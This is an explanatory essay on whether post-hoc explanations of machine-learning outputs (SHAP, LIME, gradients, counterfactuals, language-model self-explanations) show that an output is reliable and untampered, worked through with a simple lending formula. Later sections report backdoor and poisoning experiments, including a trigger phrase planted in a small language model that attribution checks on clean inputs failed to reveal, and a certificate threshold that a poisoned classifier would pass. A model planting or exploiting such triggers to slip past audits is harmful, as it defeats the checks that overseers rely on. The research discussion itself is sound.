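# Can post-hoc explanations establish that a machine-learning output is reliable and untampered?

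## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what do reliability and integrity mean?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that plays no part in computing that output. A separate procedure produces it after training, or the model itself writes it. It may be a ranking of the input features that mattered most, an image with the influential pixels highlighted, or a sentence in plain English. Researchers developed these methods because the most accurate models are often too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. People often also want to learn from an explanation whether the output is likely to be right (its reliability) and whether it came unaltered from the model that supposedly produced it (its integrity).

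### A model and a refused applicant

A trained model is a function that takes an input x, usually a list of numbers called features, and returns an output f(x), such as a score or a label. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the known answers in a collection of past cases. A person can read a model with a handful of weights, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number grows. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three features, and even that network had 941 weights.

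Consider a lender whose model is much simpler than that:

score = 0.6 × income − 0.9 × debt

The lender standardises both features by subtracting the average over all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, so zero means average and 1 means one standard deviation above it. The lender refuses anyone who scores below zero. An applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.8 earns somewhat more than average and owes a good deal more than average. Their score is 0.30 − 0.72 = −0.42, so the lender refuses them. Nobody needs an explanation method for a model with two weights, but we can see exactly how this one computes its score, so we can check each method against a known answer.

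### The main kinds of explanation

Gradient maps are the easiest kind to compute. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculated the derivative of an image classifier's score for a class (say, "dog") with respect to every pixel, which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. They reasoned from linear models, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are these derivatives. For the lender, the gradient is (0.6, −0.9) for every applicant. Multiplying it by the applicant's values, a variant called gradient × input, gives 0.30 and −0.72. Gradients can miss an important feature where the function is locally flat. If extra income stopped counting above some level, a high earner's gradient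 for income would be zero, even if that income had secured the loan.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the model's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier by asking for outputs and nothing else. The procedure makes many variations of the input x, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and runs the model on each. It gives every variation z a weight that shrinks with its distance from x. Then it fits a simple model g to the answers, usually a linear one with only a few non-zero coefficients, and those coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises

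L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance, σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as local, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any explanation with more than K words. The fit only has to be good near x. LIME recovers 0.6 and −0.9 when run directly on the lender's two features, apart from some shrinkage caused by the penalty, because the lender's model is the same linear function everywhere. On a curved model, the coefficients also depend on σ, which somebody has to choose, and on the random sample.

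A weight measures how steeply the score responds to a feature. It does not divide this applicant's −0.42 between income and debt. For that, the usual tool is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way of sharing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP on it, with features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Write v(S) for the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and d for the number of features. The share of feature i is then

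φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is a feature's average addition over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. The shares and the starting value v(∅) always add up to the output.

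For the lender, the expected score is 0 when no features are known. Revealing the applicant's income raises it to 0.30, and then revealing the debt lowers it by 0.72 to −0.42. The changes are the same in the opposite order, so the Shapley values are +0.30 for income and −0.72 for debt. Averaging over the orders matters when features interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the model x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), compared with (0, 0). Whichever feature is revealed second gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each feature half. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, and exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about twenty features, so software uses sampling instead.

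SHAP's result also depends on which cases it uses for comparison. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of reference cases, called the background data, and averages the results. The numbers above use all applicants as the background. Suppose the lender instead uses applicants who only just passed, and that they average 0.9 on income and 0.6 on debt, so their average score is zero. Against that group, the same applicant's income contributes 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.24 and the debt contributes −0.9 × (0.8 − 0.6) = −0.18. The total is still −0.42, but income has gone from a point in the applicant's favour to the main reason for the refusal. Neither answer is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

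This is a current issue in consumer credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the official guidance on US lending rules gives two example methods for choosing which reasons to report. One compares the applicant with all applicants, and the other with those at or slightly above the pass mark. The paper also examines a Shapley procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices, which measures contributions against the profile of an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this profile should be close to the pass mark, since the notice is meant to show people where they fell short.

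Counterfactual explanations leave attribution aside and describe a change that would have altered the result. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement they hold the model fixed and search for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d(x, x′) the distance from the real input. In practice the search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Their preferred distance adds up the changes feature by feature, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, which tends to produce answers that alter only one or two things. The lender's applicant would have passed with an income of 1.2 instead of 0.5, or with a debt of 0.33 instead of 0.8. Both statements are true. If the two features typically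 vary by the same amount, the search returns the debt, because the change is smaller.

Language models can also explain themselves in words. When asked why it recommended a refusal, for example, a model will write a fluent paragraph. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on these self-explanations, argues that the same process generates both the recommendation and the explanation, with no access to information about how the model arrived at the recommendation. This makes real introspection unlikely. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs.

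### Three separate claims

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. For example, one explanation might state that the lender refused the applicant because of debt. Changing the applicant's debt to the average raises the score to +0.30, a pass, while changing only the income to the average gives a score of −0.72, still a refusal. This comparison supports the explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar test to text. The experimenter inserts a detail into the prompt, and a faithful explanation mentions that detail if and only if it changed the decision.

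The definition is less precise than it sounds. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation such as a list of reasons could mean either that the decision depended on the listed features or that those features alone would have been enough to produce it. Tests built on those two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Large language models add a further difficulty because nobody observes their decision process directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies with differing assumptions, and warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's failures.

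A model is *reliable* if its error rate on the cases it is used for is low enough for the stakes. For the lender, an error is refusing someone who would have repaid or lending to someone who does not. Reliability describes a model over many cases. A single output is right or wrong, and a known error rate gives the recipient a probability that it is wrong. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, contrast reliability, which is computed by comparing predictions with outcomes, with faithfulness, which is computed from only the model and its explanation.

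An output and its explanation have *integrity* if they came from the declared model and the declared input and nobody changed them afterwards. According to *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), this means that the provider, the party that runs the model, must use the same model for every customer, use that model for both the output and the explanation, and run the explanation procedure correctly.

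Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The values +0.30 and −0.72 describe the lender's formula exactly, and would do so even if someone had made up the numbers 0.6 and 0.9, because the calculation uses no repayment records. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, I would not trust her" describes the belief correctly but does nothing to support it. Conversely, a model with an excellent record might come with a notice giving the applicant's short residence in the area as the reason for a decision, though the model never used that feature. A provider might also quietly replace its declared model with a cheaper one of equal accuracy and explain the cheaper one faithfully. The customer would then have a reliable output and a faithful explanation, but not from the declared model.

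### From the training data to the reader

These failures arise at different stages before the output reaches the recipient, starting well before the applicant applies. The lender's past cases cover only people who received loans, so they don't show how refused applicants would have behaved. Records can be wrong. They can also contain information that will be missing or meaningless when the model is used, a fault known as data leakage. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data relies on the ID number because it helps predict the diagnosis in the training data.

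Evaluation should catch this but often does not. Developers usually measure accuracy on data held back from training, but that data has the same faults as the rest, so the ID number predicts the outcome there too. Conditions also change between testing and use. After a recession, the lender's weights may no longer fit the people who apply, regardless of the test score. All of these problems concern reliability.

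The next step is inference, when the model runs on a new case. A clerk may enter the wrong debt figure. More seriously, the provider may not run the model that was evaluated. Yadav and colleagues note that confidentiality makes this easy, because an owner who keeps the model secret can swap it for particular inputs or change it after an audit. Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs address this problem by tying the provider to one secret model.

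The explanation step can also introduce problems. Even an honest provider has to pick a neighbourhood width for LIME or a background group for SHAP, and the main reason given for refusing the applicant can change with that choice. A dishonest provider can choose whichever setting gives the reason it prefers, or explain a different model from the one that made the decision. The output and explanation may then pass through a broker's website or another intermediary that can read and rewrite both. A digital signature lets the recipient detect changes made after signing, but not anything that went wrong earlier.

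The last link is the reader, who may see −0.72 beside "debt" and conclude that debt causes default, or that paying off a little of it will secure the loan. The number supports neither conclusion. It is debt's contribution to the score relative to a background group, which the notice may not mention.

### Why people expect explanations to justify trust

"Why Should I Trust You?", the LIME paper, makes the best argument for this expectation. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. They propose explanations as a solution to both problems, using a well-chosen set of explained predictions to represent the whole model. They argue that accuracy on held-back data can mislead, and that people know things about the world that the data leave out. For example, a doctor who learns that a model diagnosed flu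 because of sneezing and headache can judge whether those are sensible grounds.

The LIME paper also describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and scored 94% on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This problem was obvious from one explanation but could not be seen in the accuracy figure. In another experiment, non-experts used LIME to pick the better of two classifiers. Lundberg and Lee express a similar hope for explanations, writing that the ability to interpret a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust".

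US creditors have had to give reasons for denying credit since 1976. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, requires them to disclose the principal reasons in its official interpretation of the lending rules. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which held that rejected applicants would benefit from knowing the specific reason, such as a recent change of job. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress also wanted to discourage discrimination, expecting lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. In 2022, the CFPB stated that lenders using complex algorithms are not exempt. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the regulation still require accurate reasons.

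In Europe, Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly harms them. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Act's rules for such systems have been postponed and will apply from 2 December 2027. These laws require explanations to do less than Ribeiro and colleagues promise. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the person affected: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would change it. An applicant could achieve all three even if the model were wrong half the time.

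Still, one can argue that explanations support both properties. They support reliability by showing the model's grounds to someone who can recognise bad ones, which catches errors that the test data share with the training data. They support integrity because a provider that must give reasons every time leaves a record in which inconsistencies may show. For example, if an intermediary changed the applicant's score from −0.42 to +0.42 but left the attributions of +0.30 and −0.72 in place, anyone who knew the starting value was zero could add them and see that the total did not match the score. This check would fail if the intermediary also changed the attributions to match.

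## If an explanation is faithful, does it show that the output is right?

In practice, explanations are often unfaithful and providers are not always honest. But even a perfectly accurate account of how a model reached its output would not, on its own, give a recipient a reason to believe the output. It can do so if the recipient already knows something about the subject. Whether a recipient can do without such an account is more disputed.

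### One formula in two towns

Suppose the lender opens branches in two towns whose applicants have the same range of incomes and debts. For a year, both branches score each applicant with the usual formula but lend to everybody, whatever the score. In the first town, the formula correctly predicts whether 950 of 1,000 applicants repay. In the second, where the main employer closed that spring, it is right for 550 of 1,000, which is little better than chance.

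The applicant from the earlier example would receive the same explanation in either town, +0.30 for income and −0.72 for debt. The gradient and the counterfactual would also be the same. All these explanations are faithful, and none depends on whether applicants repay. A Shapley value depends only on the model, the applicant's features and the background group, so we can construct an example with any error rate e without changing the explanations. If we reverse a random share e of the model's verdicts and treat the result as what really happened, the model has an error rate of e.

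Someone who knows the model and the applicant's features could work out the explanation for themselves. For that person,

P(repays | model, features, explanation) = P(repays | model, features)

and the explanation makes no difference. Most recipients know much less, so they do learn something about the model. But to get from there to the chance of repayment, they need a further belief about which features go with repayment. A doctor who learns that a diagnosis rested on the patient's ID number trusts it less because she already knows that ID numbers have nothing to do with illness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same distinction: "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, as opposed to how the world works.

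### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

Oh and Jin consider a scientist who has a reliable model and a faithful explanation. She wants to conclude that the world works the way the model does. For example, she wants to infer from the model's reliance on a gene that the gene contributes to a disease.

Her conclusion is about the causes and mechanisms that produce the disease. Her two checks compare the predictions with outcomes and the explanation with the model. Neither compares the model with those causes and mechanisms, so two models could do equally well on both checks even if only one works the way the disease does. Better predictions and more precise explanations would not show which one, because that comparison would still be missing.

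Oh and Jin illustrate this with chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in 2021 to detect COVID-19, and saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were faithful. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so signs of the source helped predict the diagnosis. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

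Testing at new hospitals does not always expose such a problem. Patients' positioning for the image might correlate with the diagnosis everywhere researchers can test. A network that relies on positioning would then make the same predictions on all the available data as one that detects the disease. To tell the two apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and the data contain none. They would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, and both require already knowing something about the disease.

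A model that was right on every possible input might still work quite differently from the disease, because many mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A scientist who took its explanation as an account of the disease's biology could be right, but only by luck. Oh and Jin also consider a model with known causes built in from the start. Its explanation might describe the disease correctly, but only because the modeller had put that knowledge in. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but these still need outside support.

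The perfect model is a problem for the scientist but not for a patient, who only needs the diagnosis to be correct. Oh and Jin accept that a good record can justify believing a prediction without any account of why it is right. But their positioning example is more favourable to explanations than they suggest. The two networks have the same test record but different faithful explanations, one pointing to the lungs and the other to the patient's posture. A radiologist could tell from these explanations which network to worry about. Her knowledge comes from outside the explanations, as Oh and Jin insist, but she could not have used it to distinguish the networks if she had seen only their test records.

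### When several explanations agree

Usually nobody has a correct explanation to compare an explanation method's results with. Experimental scientists in a similar position trust a result more when several methods with different weaknesses produce it. Schuster and Boge (2025) turn this idea into two conditions in *How can we trust opaque systems?*.

*Explanation method robustness* applies to a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. If z₁ and z₂ are two cases with their outputs, d′ measures the distance between them, and d measures the distance between their explanations X, then

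d′(z₁, z₂) < ε ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

where the user sets the tolerances. The second line can be relaxed to "usually", since different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation. Similar conditions apply to similar and different models.

*Explanatory robustness* then requires different methods with the same goal to agree about the same case, after a conversion that makes their results comparable. For the lender, multiplying LIME's coefficients by the applicant's features gives the SHAP values. The methods' results must also differ when they explain clearly different cases, because methods that agreed about everything would be agreeing for the wrong reasons.

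Agreement of this kind is evidence that an explanation is faithful, but not much evidence that the output is right, since perfectly faithful methods with the same goal would agree in both of the lender's towns. Schuster and Boge write that "consistency alone does not ensure correctness". They present their conditions as necessary for trusting an explanation, and leave it to future experiments to measure how often explanations that meet them are correct.

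Agreement between models can be better evidence, because the models make predictions about the world. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) describes a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one tracking individual people in Italy and the other modelling movement between populations. A result that appears in both is less likely to come from the assumptions of either. But agreement is only good evidence if the models have different faults. Ten networks trained on the same X-rays could all learn to rely on the side markers, and then both their predictions and their explanations would agree.

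### Trusting a record of success

Durán and Formanek treat such comparisons as part of a broader position called computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from an unreliable machine is luck. If a reliable machine made it, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, and the drinker does not need to know how the machine works.

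Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend it to medicine. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, the staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

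Someone still has to show that the program is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements, comparisons between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which they regard as rather weak evidence by itself. Unlike Goldman, they expect researchers to justify these methods too, but they admit they cannot say where the justifications end.

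Durán and Jongsma argue that explanations face the same difficulty, because the program that produces an explanation is also too complicated to survey. A doctor who relies on the explanation therefore needs a reason to trust that program too. A guarantee of perfect faithfulness would remove this objection, but the example of the lender's two towns shows that the doctor would still need the record. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about explanations, since they say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

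Medicine has good precedents for trusting a treatment's record of results without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A hospital that chose a less accurate diagnostic model because it came with an explanation could miss illnesses that a more accurate model would have caught. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, adds that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes it hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for it.

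### When the record stops applying

One weakness of this position is that every record comes from particular cases. Durán and Formanek say that a reliable process will very likely be reliable again in a similar situation, all things being equal, but a recipient may not know whether the new situation is similar in the ways that matter. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of dragonflies, which find water by its polarised light. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies often land in pools of oil and get stuck.

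The lender's second town presents the same problem, because a test in the first town would have given an accurate figure of 95% that was no use in the second. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability depends on conditions. They note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable model can justify belief without an explanation, but only within the domain where it is reliable. They call for continual checks that the model still fits the population it is used on.

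An average can also hide large differences between groups. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that whether a doctor or a model is judged more reliable can depend on the level at which one assesses reliability. Suppose that 20 of the lender's 50 errors in the first town concern its 40 self-employed applicants. The formula is then right half the time for them and about 97% of the time for everyone else, so the overall figure of 95% greatly overstates its accuracy for self-employed applicants.

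Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was right for patients who would receive that care, but using it to decide who could go home would be dangerous. The remedy is to test a model on the decision it will inform, but somebody first has to notice that deciding who can go home is different from predicting who will die under usual care. A faithful explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk could help a doctor notice this.

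Reliabilists can accept this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which defends computational reliabilism, treats reliability as a reason to use an output, but one that further evidence can overturn. An explanation that shows a model relying on side markers is such evidence. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it could stop a medical model from generalising or hinder good decisions by doctors who use it.

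Even someone who is justified in believing an output may not know how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe a reliable algorithm that predicts sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The doctors could not settle this disagreement by looking at the algorithm's record or an explanation of its prediction.

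### The separation theorem

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, make the strongest case that explanations are necessary. Their separation theorem covers every measure that can be calculated from the inputs, outputs and true answers in a set of test cases. These include accuracy, calibration (whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) and conformal coverage (how often a set of candidate answers contains the true one). They prove that two models can match exactly on all these measures while their explanations differ almost completely. When conditions change, the models' accuracy can differ by any margin below 50 percentage points.

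The proof is easy to follow with the lender. Add a field for a promotional code, with the value 1 if the applicant enters the code and 0 if they leave it blank. Every test applicant leaves it blank. One model ignores the field, and somebody has tampered with the other:

honest score = 0.6 × income − 0.9 × debt + 0 × code

altered score = 0.6 × income − 0.9 × debt + 8 × code

The two models give every test applicant the same score, so any statistic calculated from those scores is also the same. After launch, anyone who knows the code gains 8 points, and the refused applicant's score rises from −0.42 to 7.58. The gradients reveal the tampering, since they are (0.6, −0.9, 0) for the original model and (0.6, −0.9, 8) for the altered one.

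Shakhovska and colleagues checked the theorem on a synthetic problem with twelve features, again with a planted weight of 8. The two models made identical test predictions, but under the changed conditions one was 82% accurate and the other 41%. The researchers also show that the models remain hard to tell apart if the extra feature varies slightly in the test data instead of staying at zero.

The proof is valid, but it does not show that explanations are necessary, because it assumes that the tester sees only ordinary cases. Someone who could send inputs to the lender's model could fill in the code and watch the score jump, without seeing a gradient or a weight. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, within the theorem's constraints, nobody can certify a model against such failures in advance if it is available only through a vendor's interface. That conclusion no longer holds once the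 tester can choose unusual inputs. When there are millions of possible inputs, guessing the right one may be hopeless, and access to the model's internals could help greatly. But the theorem shows only that the tester needs some evidence from beyond the ordinary test cases, and an explanation is one way to get it.

The kind of explanation also matters. With the test applicants as background, SHAP would give the code a value of 8 × (0 − 0) = 0 for every one of them, as it would for the unaltered model. The gradient does reveal the 8, but it is a perfectly faithful description of a bad model. Shakhovska and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean closeness to a reference explanation from a model in good condition. By the cosine similarity used in their experiments, the altered lender scores about 0.13 out of 1. An auditor therefore needs either a trusted reference or the knowledge that a promotional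 code should not affect a loan.

Their experiment with Telegram messages gives a better idea of how useful explanations can be. They collected 30,066 messages from eleven channels covering the war in Ukraine and trained a linear classifier to predict which would be widely forwarded. They planted a rare cue in a share of the widely forwarded training messages, then added it to other messages at deployment. As the planted share rose from zero to 80%, the share of those other messages that the classifier wrongly predicted would be widely forwarded rose from 28% to 88%. Conformal coverage stayed at its 90% target. Accuracy on validation data that matched the training data improved from 73% to 89%, because the cue made the task easier.

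The explanations did change, and the planted cue accounted for half of the twenty largest increases in attribution, which would have given a reader good reason to investigate. The overall distance from the reference explanation rose from 0.10 to 0.18, closely tracking the attack's success. However, Shakhovska and colleagues set the limit for their certificate at 0.20, so an automatic check at that limit would have passed the classifier.

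With a small language model, the explanations did not reveal the attack. The attack planted a trigger phrase in 20% of one class of training messages and succeeded 99% of the time. The researchers calculated attributions on clean messages, which did not contain the trigger, and found no sign of it. They report this as a limit of their method. Like the accuracy check, the explanation check failed because it used only ordinary cases.

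Explanations also added some information when nobody was attacking the model. On 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, measures based on predictions accounted for 57% of the variation in a classifier's true error rate across different conditions. Adding a measure of how far its explanations had drifted raised this to 67%. The gain is worthwhile, but the researchers could establish it only by comparing the classifier's predictions with the true answers.

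## Do explanations describe the model accurately when nobody is cheating?

Even when the provider is honest, real explanations are often not perfectly faithful to the model, unlike those in the example of the lender's two towns. Researchers usually rely on indirect tests because they have no correct explanation to compare them with. These tests show that some attribution methods barely depend on the model, while others answer a different question from the one their users have in mind. Language models' written reasoning often omits something that changed the answer, although their explanations are more informative than the first studies suggested.

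### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into two tests for maps that highlight the pixels behind an image classification. The first test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compares the map with the original at each step. The second trains a copy of the network on the same images with their labels shuffled. The copy memorises over 95% of the shuffled labels but can only guess on new images. If a method produces much the same map for both networks, the map cannot explain how the real network tells the classes apart.

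Plain gradients and GradCAM, which takes gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back to the pixels, failed. Its maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was random, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model or training data. An edge detector would outline a bird in a photo too, so a map that outlines the bird does not establish that the network recognised it.

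Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image (often a black one) to the real image, gave a mixed result. After the scrambling, the bird was still visible in its maps, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, lost their relation to the original signs almost immediately. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that Integrated Gradients passes only if the comparison keeps the signs.

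Binder and colleagues also found that a method can pass by being noisy. One of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that produced random dots would therefore get an excellent result. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

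A faithful map may also stay the same when layers are scrambled. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whether the upper layers are trained or random. This argument is weaker when the lower layers are random too. But when Binder and colleagues used a different test, blurring parts of the image and measuring the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient. They conclude that scrambling cannot rank explanation methods. It can still show that a method ignores the model altogether.

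Researchers still use the test, but they choose the similarity measure more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately omits the measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the measure. After full scrambling, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, which looks like a clear failure. But the same map seems to pass when judged by its most important patches, since only 11% of them were the same as before, about what chance would produce.

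### When methods disagree

Another indirect test is to compare several methods' explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen methods disagree. They were most bothered when the methods listed different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs.

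Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on models for four datasets of criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. On a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked with the same large patches of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

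Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the criminal records, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how steeply the score responds to a feature, and the second measures how much the feature contributed. The lender's model produces the same split. For an applicant with an income of −0.5, the gradient for income is +0.6 and the contribution is −0.30, and both are correct despite their opposite signs.

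Even methods that all measure contributions can differ. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the differences to how methods divide the joint effect of interacting features and how they treat correlated ones. Suppose the lender's file also records each applicant's district, which the formula ignores. Incomes in our applicant's district average 0.5, and debt is unrelated to either income or district. One version of SHAP fills in unknown features from all applicants, and it gives the district a value of zero. Another fills them in from applicants who share the known features. There, learning the district raises the expected score to 0.30 before the applicant's income is known, so district and income each get 0.15. The first version describes the formula, while the second describes what can be inferred from the file about the formula's result. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two coincide only when the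 features are independent.

Random sampling also makes explanations vary. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

Practitioners could resolve many of these conflicts by first deciding what to ask about the model, but few seem to do so. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

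### What a correct Shapley value leaves open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what someone can learn about a model from exactly calculated attributions. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *Complete* means that the attributions and the background average add up to the output, as they do for SHAP. *Linear* here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

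A recipient usually wants to know what would happen if a feature changed somewhat. Suppose our applicant, with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.8, asks whether earning a little more would help. The background consists of two people with incomes of −1 and 1 and average debts. Compare the lender's usual formula with one that favours middling incomes:

usual score = 0.6 × income − 0.9 × debt

peaked score = 0.6 − 0.6 × |income| − 0.9 × debt

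Both formulas give the applicant a score of −0.42. In both, the income part is 0.30 for the applicant and averages zero over the background, so every complete and linear method attributes +0.30 to income and −0.72 to debt. But if the applicant's income rose to 0.7, the usual score would rise by 0.12 and the peaked score would fall by 0.12. The applicant cannot tell from the +0.30 attribution which would happen.

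The theorem shows that this can be done for any two behaviours near any applicant. It needs two assumptions. The background must include values of the feature outside the range that the question is about, as −1 and 1 are here. And the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with a suitable bend outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Now let someone use the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Call their chance of recognising a rising model the specificity and their chance of recognising a falling one the sensitivity, each taken for the model on which their rule does worst. Then

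specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. That already reaches this limit, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better result.

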